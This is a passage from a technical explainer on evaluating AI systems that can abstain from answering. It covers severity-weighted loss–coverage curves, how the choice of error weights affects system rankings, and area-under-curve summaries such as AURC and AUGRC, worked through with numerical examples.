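| 100% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 26% | 63% |

B's unweighted risk was never higher than A's. Its severity-weighted loss is also no higher up to 40% coverage, but beyond that it is higher. At 50% coverage, B's loss per answer is 2.0 and A's is 0.4. With no abstention, B's is 1.2 and A's is 0.5.

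B's confidence score also looks much worse when errors are weighted by severity. If B withheld answers at random, its average loss per answer would be 1.2 at any coverage. Using the score gives a higher loss than that between 50% and 90% coverage, because the score ranks the one severe error above five less harmful answers. On plain risk at 50% coverage, the same score did better than random withholding, with a risk of 20% compared with 30%.

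These results depend on one answer and on giving it a weight of 10. If its weight is w, B's loss per answer at full coverage is (w + 2)/10, which is higher than A's only if w is above 3. Evaluators base severity weights on expert ratings, votes or money amounts, among other sources, and their choice can change which system has the lower loss.

### Weights for questions and weights for errors

An evaluator can base the severity weight on the question or on the mistake. If a question asks for the maximum dose of a drug, an answer slightly below the true maximum may do little harm, while one ten times too high could kill the patient. Weighting by question gives these two errors the same weight.

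Weighting questions lets the evaluator set the weights once, before running any system, and apply them to every system. It also gives correct answers a weight, which is needed to calculate the weighted error rate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) sorts questions about medical images into three levels of harm by question type. For example, it puts questions about the kind of scan at a lower level than questions about whether the image shows an abnormality.

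Weighting errors by severity describes harm more accurately than counting them equally, but someone has to judge each mistake, and knowing which system made it may influence that judgment. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) avoids this problem for multiple-choice questions. Two radiologists and a radiology resident graded every wrong option on 169 questions without seeing how the models had performed. They graded an option as high severity if choosing it could plausibly lead to substantial harm or a major delay in diagnosis, and as moderate if the effect would be limited or reversible. This method requires knowing every possible wrong answer in advance, so it can't be used for open questions.

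*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* multiplies a weight for each call's stakes, from 1 for minor inconvenience to 10 for life safety, by a weight for what the system did.

A question with only two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so a weight for the question is also a weight for the error. Kang and Mussmann work in this setting and define the weight as the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one, which can be small when either action is defensible.

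In the ten-question example, the weight of an error depends only on the question. If it depended on the wrong answer given, A could have got the same question wrong in a harmless way and still had five errors of weight 1.

### Coverage in questions and coverage in workload

The horizontal axis can also use weights. Ordinary coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, while weighted coverage is the share of the total weight:

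weighted coverage = (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (w₁ + … + w_N).

The ten questions in the example have a total weight of 19. At 40% coverage, B has answered four questions of weight 1, so its weighted coverage is 4/19, or 21%. At the same coverage, A has answered the heavy question, and its weighted coverage is 13/19, or 68%. B has made no errors at this point, but it has answered only low-severity questions.

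Khanmohammadi and colleagues use weights on both axes. Their "harm-weighted yield" is the largest share of the weighted workload a system can accept while keeping its weighted error rate within a limit. With a limit of 20% in the example, A reaches a yield of 89% by giving its eight most confident answers, and B's yield is 21%. Without weights, B ranks higher, since at a risk of 20% it can answer 70% of the questions and A only 20%.

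Kang and Mussmann mix the two conventions, plotting the weighted error rate on the vertical axis and coverage by number of examples on the horizontal axis. This is reasonable for an operator whose staff can check a fixed number of cases. Weighted coverage makes more sense if serious cases take longer to check, or if the operator wants to know how much of the important work the system can take over. The two versions of coverage can differ so much that "80% coverage" means little unless the reader knows which one is meant.

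The arithmetic is the same when the weights have nothing to do with harm. *COVER* (2026) studies software that labels sleep stages in overnight recordings, and weights each segment so that every sleeper counts equally, however long the recording. Suppose the software accepts 900 of one person's 1,000 segments and 100 of another's 500. It has accepted 67% of all segments, but its weighted coverage is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%. If 45 of the first person's accepted segments and 20 of the second's are wrong, the plain risk is 65/1,000, or 6.5%. The weighted risk is (0.045 + 0.040) / (0.90 + 0.20), or 7.7%.

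### Which answers to withhold first

To keep the loss low at a given coverage, a system should first withhold the answers with the highest expected loss. If the stakes of a question are known,

expected loss = probability that the answer is wrong × severity weight.

An answer with a 20% chance of being wrong and a severity weight of 1 has an expected loss of 0.2. An answer with a 5% chance of being wrong and a severity weight of 10 has an expected loss of 0.5. The system should withhold the second answer before the first, even though the second is more likely to be right.

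Suppose a system gives an answer with an expected loss of 0.5 and withholds one with an expected loss of 0.2. Swapping them lowers its total expected loss by 0.3 without changing the number of answers it gives. A swap like this lowers the total whenever an answer the system gives has a higher expected loss than one it withholds. Once no such pair is left, the system is giving the k answers with the lowest expected losses, and no other set of k answers has a lower total.

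Franc and colleagues prove this for any non-negative loss. When all errors are equally severe, the rule reduces to sorting by the probability of being wrong, which is the best order for the unweighted curve. The rule also covers partial errors. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applies it to tasks such as extracting names from a text, where the loss runs from 0 for a perfect list to 1 for a list that misses every name.

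*Leveraging Uncertainty* gives an everyday case from fraud detection.

*Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) points out that spending $50 to investigate a $5 transaction makes no sense, however uncertain the system is. If the system has a 50% chance of being wrong about a $5 payment and a 2% chance of being wrong about a $5,000 payment, the expected losses are $2.50 and $100. An investigator with time for only one should check the $5,000 payment.

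To apply the rule to System B, we again assume that its confidence scores run from 0.99 down to 0.90, and we treat them as probabilities. The heavy question has a score of 0.95, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. No other answer has an expected loss above 0.10, so B should answer the heavy question last.

| Coverage | A: loss per answer | B, sorted by confidence | B, sorted by expected loss |
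|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

At 90% coverage, B's loss is now 0.22, half of A's 0.44. B has the lower loss at every coverage from 30% to 90%, and A has the lower loss only when both systems must answer every question. A fair comparison would let A consider the stakes too when choosing which questions to answer. If A also left the heavy question until last, its loss at 90% coverage would rise to 0.56, because it would be withholding a correct answer.

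#### The size of the scores starts to matter

Sorting answers by expected loss depends on the values of the confidence scores, while the unweighted curve depends only on their order. Suppose two answers have scores of 0.99 and 0.80 and severity weights of 10 and 1. Their expected losses, (1 − score) × weight, are 0.1 and 0.2, so the system withholds the second answer before the first. But if the system is overconfident and the true probabilities of being right are 0.90 and 0.60, the expected losses are 1.0 and 0.4, and it should withhold the first answer before the second. Recalibration can therefore improve a loss–coverage curve, even though it barely changes a risk–coverage curve.

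Estienne and colleagues make the broader point that the score should match the loss. One minus the top probability is the right score when all errors are equally serious, and entropy is right for a different measure of loss. A system may withhold the wrong answers if its score is designed for a loss other than the one its users face.

#### When coverage counts workload

The swapping argument assumes that each withheld answer reduces coverage by the same amount. If coverage counts workload, withholding the answer to a question of weight 10 reduces coverage ten times as much as withholding one of weight 1. The best order then depends on the expected loss per unit of weight, which is the probability of being wrong. This is again the ordinary order, from most to least likely to be right, apart from small adjustments because a system can't answer part of a question. An evaluator who changes the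 horizontal axis may therefore also need to change the order of the answers.

#### Changing the answer

Severity can affect which answer a system should give. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule that a system should choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a scan has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of showing a tumor, and that missing a tumor has a loss of 10 while a false alarm has a loss of 1. Answering "harmless" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10, or 2.0. Answering "tumor" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, so the system should answer "tumor" even though that answer is probably wrong.

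A system that follows this rule can have a higher error rate but a lower loss. Its whole curve may move, including the right end, which reordering the answers cannot change.

### Stakes must be visible beforehand

Sorting by expected loss requires the system to know or estimate the stakes before anyone grades the answer. A bank, for example, knows the size of a payment when it arrives. Hepburn, McConville and colleagues (2018) study this favorable case in *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs*, where each example's costs are available both in training and in use.

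In many other cases, the severity of an error isn't known when the system answers. Some of Kang and Mussmann's weights are based on how strongly human annotators agreed about an example. These weights don't depend on the system's answer, but they aren't available for a new example that nobody has annotated. Their curves sort the answers by ordinary confidence. If B's heavily weighted question looked just like the other nine, B would have no basis for withholding that answer, and its loss at 50% coverage would stay at 2.0.

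A system can try to predict hidden stakes, but *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* explains that this is difficult because costs and probabilities are generally not independent.

Expected loss per question is the error rate multiplied by the average severity weight of the wrong answers, which can differ from the average weight of all the questions. Suppose a system gets 10% of a certain type of medical question wrong, and these questions have an average weight of 2. If most of the errors involve patients with complications, the average weight of the errors might be 8. The expected loss would then be 0.8, but using the average weight of all the questions would give only 0.2.

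Franc and colleagues propose training a second model on past answers to predict the loss directly, then sorting new answers by predicted loss. This avoids multiplying two estimates.

An evaluator should not sort answers by severity grades assigned after the errors were known. If only errors receive grades, sorting by grade puts every correct answer first. The resulting curve would be the lowest possible for those answers, and no real system could reproduce it.

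### Reading the curve

An error of weight w at the k-th answer changes the loss per answer by (w − L)/k, where L is the loss per answer before it. B's severe error comes fifth, after four correct answers, so the loss per answer rises by 10/5, or 2.0. If the error had come first, the curve would have started at 10. The loss-per-question curve rises by w/N wherever the error occurs, here by 1.0. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* recommends dividing by all questions, partly because a confident error affects the loss per answer so strongly.

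By the same formula, a wrong answer lowers the loss per answer when w is smaller than L. B's eighth and ninth answers are both wrong, yet its loss per answer falls from 1.43 to 1.38 and then to 1.33, because these two minor errors are averaged with an earlier severe one. A falling curve therefore doesn't mean that the added answers are good. The added errors do show up in the loss per question, which rises from 1.0 to 1.2 over the same range, and in the weighted error rate, which also rises.

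The slope formula from the risk–coverage curve, with loss in place of risk, gives the average loss of the answers added between two coverages. Between 40% and 50% coverage, B's added answer has a loss of (0.5 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 0) / 0.1, or 10. Between 70% and 90% coverage, the average is 1.0.

The floor now also assumes that errors are ordered from least to most severe. B's floor is zero up to 70% coverage, 0.13 at 80%, 0.22 at 90% and 1.2 at 100%. At 90%, B reaches its floor by holding back the heavy question.

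Kotte gives a general bound on how much a system must withhold to reach a target. If the average loss with no abstention is μ, the target is α and the largest possible loss is M, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (M − α)

of its answers. For B to reach a loss of 0.22, this is (1.2 − 0.22) / (10 − 0.22), or 10%. A's largest loss is only 1, and to reach the same target it would have to withhold at least (0.5 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or 36%, which means four of its ten answers. When most of the harm comes from a few answers, a system can avoid it by withholding very little, provided that it can tell which answers those are.

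#### Crossings

The curves of A and B cross between 40% and 50% coverage. Kang and Mussmann also found a crossing, in software that detects turkey injuries in photographs. They compared ordinary training with training that gives more weight to examples where errors are more serious. With no abstention, weighted training had the lower weighted error rate, 3.6% against 4.2%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Below about 50% coverage, weighted training had the higher rate. A farm whose staff check most of the photographs themselves might therefore do better with ordinary training.

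#### Showing both curves

Evaluators should show the loss–coverage curve beside the unweighted curve. In the ten-question example, readers would miss B's severe error if they saw only the unweighted curve, and with only the weighted curve they couldn't tell that B makes fewer mistakes than A or that a single answer accounts for 10 of B's 12 units of loss. A developer would want to know this, because fixing one serious weakness takes different work from reducing errors in general.

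The radiology paper similarly treats severity as an addition to the usual accuracy measures. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* reports unweighted error rates in its main results and uses weights only in a separate measure. Listing the number of errors at each severity level also helps, because readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### Names for the curve

"Loss–coverage curve" is not a standard name. Franc and colleagues use "risk–coverage curve" for any loss, weighted or not. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for a general loss and reserves "selective error" for the case where every error counts as 1. Kang and Mussmann call their weighted plots both "risk-coverage curves" and "selective classification curves". If the total loss is divided by the number of all questions, rather than only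 those answered, the vertical axis shows what *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* calls "generalized risk".

The word "risk" causes the most confusion. In much of the research on abstention, it means a plain error rate. The EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. An unweighted risk–coverage curve leaves out severity, and a paper that reports "5% risk" may be describing either quantity. The formula is a safer guide than the name. It should show whether errors are weighted, what the total is divided by, and whether coverage is measured in questions or workload.

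## Choosing severity weights, and how much they change the result

To draw a severity-weighted loss–coverage curve, someone has to choose the severity weights, which set how much more a severe error counts than a minor one. In the few studies that tried several sets of unequal weights, the systems' ranking mostly stayed the same. Switching from equal to unequal weights can change the ranking much more.

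### Where weights come from

The method that takes the least work gives one weight to each type of question. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model to assign their 41 types of medical-image question to the three levels of harm. They reviewed the assignments themselves, but no clinician checked them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) gives each of 150 questions about UK building regulations a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for its safety consequences. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* weights phone calls by what is at stake: 10 for life safety, 5 for financial loss or fraud, 4 for a duty to a vulnerable customer, 2 for privacy or compliance, and 1 for friction in the service.

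Other evaluators grade each error. *ERRORQUAKE* scores every response from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1.0, the wrong year for a major event 2.0, the wrong law in answer to a legal question 3.0, and an invented statute 4.0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. A language model looks for broken rules, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and each violation gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts.

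A severity grade doesn't always measure harm. The *ERRORQUAKE* scale mostly describes how wrong an answer is, so an invented book can score 4.0 while a wrong drug dose might score 3.0. An evaluator interested in harm would grade the wrong dose as more severe.

Weights can also come from an existing measure of consequences. *Beyond Information Seeking* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to question patients before a diagnosis and took its weights from DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients that assigns a severity level to each disease. A wrong diagnosis has a weight of 1 for the mildest disease and 3 for the most serious. Similarly, a bank can use the size of a payment, and a hospital could in principle use years of healthy life lost. The evaluator then doesn't have to invent a scale, but these measures cover only part of the harm. For example, the size of a payment leaves out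 the trouble caused to a customer whose card the bank wrongly blocks.

Expert panels, like the radiologists who graded the wrong options in the multiple-choice study, take more time than any of these methods.

### What a ratio of 10 to 1 means

The ratio between two severity weights sets how many of the less severe errors count the same as one of the more severe. With weights of 10 and 1, one life-safety error counts the same as ten errors that annoy a caller, so a system that makes one life-safety error scores better than one that annoys eleven callers. Anyone who would prefer the second system needs a higher ratio, which they can find by raising the number of annoyed callers until they have no preference between the two systems.

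The ratio also determines how cautious a system should be. At 10 to 1, a 1% chance of a life-safety error has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of a minor one. At 1,000 to 1, a 0.01% chance of a life-safety error is enough to match that 10% chance, and 0.01% is lower than most confidence scores could reliably estimate.

*SkillDRE* (2026), which scores add-on skills for AI agents by their high-, medium- and low-severity findings, uses weights of 10,000, 1,000 and 10. These weights are meant to ensure that no reduction in lesser findings can offset an extra high-severity one. The paper describes this priority as a design choice, not a measure of relative harm. Even weights this far apart achieve the aim only while the counts stay small, because ten medium-severity findings weigh as much as one high-severity finding.

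| Source | What gets a weight | Weights | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | Question | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | Disease | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Broken rule | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Question type | 1, 2, 4 or 1, 3, 9 | 4 or 9 |
| *ERRORQUAKE*, if scores serve as weights | Answer | 0.5 to 4 | 8 |
| *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* | Type of call | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 | 10 |
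| *SkillDRE* | Finding | 10, 1,000, 10,000 | 1,000 |

Most of these ratios are probably lower than people's real judgments. Few people would say a death is only ten times as bad as an annoying phone call. A low ratio stops one rare error from deciding the whole result, which is a reasonable statistical aim, but it also makes the total a poor measure of harm.

### When weights can change the order

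Loss per answer is the risk times the average weight of the wrong answers, so weighting reverses the order of two systems only if the one with fewer errors makes sufficiently worse errors on average. If one system makes 10 errors and another makes 12, the first has a higher loss only if the average weight of its errors is more than 20% higher.

Sometimes an evaluator can settle the order without choosing any weights. Suppose that errors are minor, moderate or major. Let N₁ be the number of all errors, N₂ the number that are moderate or worse, and N₃ the number that are major. Then

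total loss = w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃.

If the weights never fall as severity rises, none of the three multipliers is negative. So if one system has no more errors than the other at or above each severity level, its loss can't be higher, whatever the exact weights. If each system has fewer errors than the other at or above some level, which one has the lower loss depends on the weights.

The counts in *ERRORQUAKE* include examples of both. The benchmark has 10,000 queries in eight subjects, and language models judged the responses of 21 open-weight models. The table covers four of those models on about 4,000 of the queries, with no abstention. Scores of 0.5 to 1.5 count as minor, 2.0 and 2.5 as moderate, and 3.0 or more as major. The grouping and the weights are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

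| Model | Errors per 1,000 answers | Moderate or worse | Major | Loss per answer, weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 3, 9 | Weights 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 387 | 306 | 63 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 1.38 | 8.79 |
| Ministral-14B | 586 | 100 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 587 | 69 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 592 | 56 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.39 |

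Gemma-3-4B makes by far the fewest errors, but it has the highest loss with weights of 1, 2 and 4. Steeper weights don't change the order further. If moderate and major errors share a single weight, Gemma-3-4B has a higher loss than Qwen3-Next-80B once that weight is above about 1.8.

The choice of weights hardly affects the comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. The two models make almost the same number of errors in total and almost the same number of major errors, but DeepSeek-V3.2 makes fewer errors that are moderate or worse. It therefore has the lower loss under any weights that count moderate errors clearly more heavily than minor ones.

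### Severity distributions at similar error rates

*ERRORQUAKE* itself summarizes severity without weights, using a formula from the study of earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, the paper fits

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m.

When b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. With a smaller b, the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises, so a larger share of them should be severe.

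The paper reports that 85 of the 210 pairs formed by the 21 models have error rates within 5 percentage points of each other and 95% confidence intervals for b that don't overlap. That count uses human scoring. With model judges, the count was 31. The lower count is better documented, because the paper's human validation study covers 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs.

A difference in b also doesn't necessarily mean a difference in harm. In the paper's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B made about 17 major errors each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer errors that were moderate or worse, even though its lower b (0.655 against 1.122) suggests that it makes more of the severe errors. One reason is that the values of b can describe different parts of the severity scale. In the full run, the fit for DeepSeek-V3.2 starts at a severity of 0.5 and the fit for Ministral-14B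 at 2.5. When the fit for Ministral-14B also starts at 0.5, its b drops to 0.53, below DeepSeek-V3.2's.

The raw counts are easier to interpret, and they show that models with similar error rates can differ in how many major errors they make. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B got 61% and 59% of the queries wrong, but Llama-3.1-8B made about three times as many major errors, 9.8 per 1,000 answers against 3.3. The paper describes differences of an order of magnitude at matched accuracy, but in its table of counts, models within 5 percentage points of each other in accuracy differ in major errors by a factor of at most about 3.5.

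### Medical images: a stable order and a lower yield

Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated their harm-weighted yield under three sets of weights. This yield is the share of the weighted workload that a system can take on within an error limit. Five models that process images and text answered SLAKE's 2,094 questions about X-rays and other scans. The table shows the yield for several confidence scores at an error limit of 20%.

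| Confidence score | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR, a trained probe | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| P(True) | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| Token probabilities | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| InternalInspector, a trained probe | 23.8% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Token entropy | 22.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |

The order barely changes. Token probabilities and InternalInspector swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap. The yields fall by roughly half under the steepest weights. The models got 79% of the low-harm questions right but only 43% of the high-harm ones, and so few of the accepted answers were to high-harm questions. With BICR and equal weights, the share was 5%, compared with 15% in the whole set.

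About half of BICR's drop comes from measuring yield as a share of the weighted workload instead of a share of answers. The answers it accepts under equal weights are 34.6% of all answers but only about 27.6% of the workload under the steepest weights, because so few of them are high-harm. The rest of the drop, to 19.9%, comes from withholding more answers to keep the weighted error rate within 20%. The halved yield therefore doesn't mean the system can answer only half as many questions.

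On GMAI-MMBench, a larger set that covers many medical specialties, the yield rose with steeper weights, from 4.5% to 7.7% for BICR. The models answered 50% of the high-harm questions in this set correctly, compared with 38% of the low-harm ones. An evaluator can't tell from the weights alone whether they will raise or lower the yield. All these yields are upper limits, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same answers they scored.

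### Cases where the weights changed little

In He's thesis, weighting raised the error rate by 0.5 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 4%. The confidence interval for the difference included zero in 87 of 95 cases.

The weights could not have raised the error rate much. They add up to 386 over 150 questions, an average of 2.57, so even if every error had been on a question of weight 3, the rate would have risen by only about 17% (3 / 2.57 ≈ 1.17). It could have fallen further, by 61%, if every error had been on a question of weight 1. At least 86 of the 150 questions must have had the top weight, and a scale that puts most questions in its top category can't show much concentration of errors there.

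*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* replaced weights of 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the ranking of the systems didn't change. The ranking did depend on whether the score penalized a system for putting off a decision or doing nothing. The harm score and plain accuracy ranked the systems differently, with a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The stakes weights explain only part of this difference, because the harm score also depends on what the system did on each call.

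Weights may have more effect when they are used to train a system. Li and colleagues trained one model with equal penalties for all wrong diagnoses and another with penalties based on severity, keeping everything else the same. Out of 1,000 synthetic patients, the first model failed to diagnose 87 correctly and the second 69. Among the 667 patients with more serious conditions, failures fell from 46 to 29, which accounts for 17 of the 18 fewer failures overall. The second model had lower plain and weighted error rates. Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

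### Agreement between graders

Human graders can agree fairly well on severity. In the *ERRORQUAKE* validation study, the three human raters had an intraclass correlation of 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.85. The model judges agreed less, with 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two.

The judges were also too harsh. An expert checked 340 answers that they had scored 2.0 and would have given 0 or 0.5 to 33.5% of them. The share ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Because this bias varies between systems, it can change their ranking, which a uniform bias might not do.

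This is a reason for some caution about the reversal between Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-Next-80B. If 55% of Gemma-3-4B's moderate errors were actually correct answers and none of Qwen3-Next-80B's were, Gemma-3-4B would have the lower loss at weights of 1, 2 and 4, but still the higher loss at 1, 3 and 9. Gemma-3-4B's lead in unweighted error rate was also smaller in the full run, where it got 56% of the queries wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B got 61% wrong.

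A finer scale may not help, because the ranking of the systems can then depend on distinctions that graders can't reliably make, which makes it weak evidence about the systems. In a pilot, human raters reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. When the nine levels were merged into seven, the new ranking of the models by b had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16.

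Agreement was lower in He's thesis. A blind second rating gave the same weight to 91 of the 150 questions (61%). About 49% would have matched by chance, because so many questions had the same weight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.226. Such noisy weights can hide a real effect, since random weights would leave the error rate unchanged on average. The 4% increase is therefore weak evidence that errors were spread evenly over more and less serious questions.

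### Are the weights arbitrary?

A plain error count also uses severity weights, all equal to 1. It treats a wrong middle name and an invented statute as equally bad, which almost nobody believes. A common objection to unequal weights is that they are arbitrary. Weights of 1 and 3, for example, may be wrong too, but they are probably closer to most people's views than equal weights.

The objection is stronger against an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results. In the four-model table, Gemma-3-4B wins with equal weights and Qwen3-Next-80B wins with weights of 1, 2 and 4, so an evaluator could pick the weights that favor the model they prefer. Always using equal weights would at least prevent this.

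*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only the order of severities, not exact numbers. It ranks groups of people by how serious it is when AI incidents harm them. Giving the general public a severity of 9 instead of 10 changes nothing as long as it stays at the top. This makes the result less arbitrary, but an order alone can't determine how many minor errors are as bad as one severe error. Without that number, we can't compare systems like Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-Next-80B, which each do better at some severity level.

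An evaluator can also keep the most severe failures out of the average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. This suits errors that no number of good answers could make up for, and the evaluator can still weight less serious errors.

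### Repeating the comparison under several scales

Evaluators should fix their main weights before seeing any results, then repeat the comparison with other weights and report whether the systems' ranking stays the same. A reasonable minimum is to try equal weights, weights of 1, 2 and 4, and weights of 1, 3 and 9. A much steeper scale is also worth trying, although chance then affects the result more. At weights of 1, 10 and 100, about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's loss comes from its 17 or so major errors.

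Changing one weight at a time shows which weights affect the result. *CAPE* (2026), which ranks software vulnerabilities by weighting several kinds of evidence, multiplies each weight in turn by 0.5 and by 1.5, then compares the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of vulnerability pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

Across 30 cases, the median tau was at least 0.93 for every weight, so more than 96% of pairs kept their order in the median case. But halving either of two weights lowered tau below 0.90 in more than a third of the cases, and the lowest value was 0.76. Those two weights therefore need to be chosen most carefully.

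The evaluator should also recalculate the result from each grader's scores separately, to see how much it depends on the grader. *ERRORQUAKE* used two model judges on about 4,000 queries and counted 30 pairs of models with similar error rates but different severity distributions. Other ways of choosing or combining the judges' scores gave between 7 and 58 pairs.

On a loss–coverage curve, the evaluator has to check the order of the systems at every coverage chosen for the comparison. If the systems sort their answers by expected loss, new weights also change which answers they withhold, so the evaluator has to sort the answers again for each scale. Losses are comparable only within one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2's losses of 0.66 and 1.60 in the table, for example, describe the same errors scored on different scales.

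If the order does change, the most useful figure to report is the weight at which it changes. For Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-Next-80B, that weight is about 1.8. Readers who consider a moderate error at least twice as bad as a minor one can see that, on these grades, Qwen3-Next-80B does less harm.

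## Areas under the curve and the cost of abstaining

A risk–coverage curve gives a separate risk for every coverage, which makes it hard to rank many confidence scores or to use the curve as a training objective. The usual single-number summary is the area under the curve, which averages the risk over all coverages. Averaging hides where on the curve a system does well, and different ways of averaging can rank the same two systems differently. An evaluator who knows how much loss to assign to an abstention can instead find the point on each curve with the lowest combined loss from errors and abstentions.

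### AURC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv defined the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. For N answers, it is the average of the N risks on the curve:

AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N.

A lower AURC is better. In the ten-question example, System A's risks add up to 3.06 and System B's to 1.39, so their AURCs are 0.306 and 0.139. If the confidence scores were uninformative, each system's AURC would on average equal its overall error rate, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

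Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Since it uses the whole curve, an evaluator can't improve a system's result by choosing a favorable coverage afterwards. But most users have some idea what coverage they need. A clinic that must answer at least 70% of its questions doesn't need the risks at lower coverages, which make up most of the average. *Investigating the Failure Modes of the AUC metric* (2022) compared ten models and warned that a better area doesn't always mean better selective answering.

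Papers also calculate the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range from 1/N to 1. This would give A an area of 0.313 and B 0.138. The paper also cautions that the average of five areas from separate test sets can differ noticeably from the area under one pooled curve.

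Cochran couldn't tell whether the areas in an earlier study covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage. The study reported an area of 0.068 for a perfect ordering at 63% accuracy. That ordering should have an area of about 0.08 over the whole curve, or about 0.01 over the shorter range, so the published figure matches neither. For one model in Cochran's repeat of the study, the study's main claim held over one range but not the other.

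### The extra weight of confident errors

An error in position t raises the risk at that position and at every later one. Its total contribution to AURC is

(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N.

With ten answers, an error on the most confident answer adds 0.293 to the area under the risk–coverage curve, 29 times the 0.010 added by an error on the least confident. A's error on its third most confident answer adds 0.143, more than B's three errors combined.

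*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* shows that, with many answers, each error in AURC has a weight of −ln q, where q is the share of all answers that are at least as confident as that error. The weights average 1 over all answers, so AURC is an error rate in which confident errors count for more. An error at the top 1% mark has a weight of 4.6, while one in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69.

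This weighting can determine which system has the lower AURC. Suppose Systems C and D each give ten answers and get two wrong. C's errors are its most and least confident answers, and D's are its fifth and sixth most confident. C's AURC is 0.303, about twice D's 0.149. But C has the lower risk at every coverage from 60% to 90%, so it is the better choice for a user who needs coverage in that range.

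Traub, Bungert and colleagues describe a real case in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, where they compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One was more accurate and its confidence score better separated right answers from wrong ones, yet it had the worse AURC. Much of the difference came from a few very confident errors. Only four of the more accurate classifier's 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of its answers, and the images in those four cases were ambiguous or mislabeled.

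### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the wrong-answer rate instead of the risk, and call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. In the ten-question example, the running error counts add up to 21 for A and 11 for B. Dividing by 10 turns the counts into wrong-answer rates, and dividing by 10 again averages them, which gives an AUGRC of 0.21 for A and 0.11 for B.

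An error in position t adds (N − t + 1) / N² to this average. With ten answers, an error adds 0.10 if it is in the most confident answer and 0.01 if it is in the least confident, a ratio of 10 instead of 29. Systems C and D both have an AUGRC of 0.11.

AUGRC depends on only two properties of a system. One is its accuracy, written acc below. The other is the AUROC of its confidence score, the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one. The formula is

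AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)².

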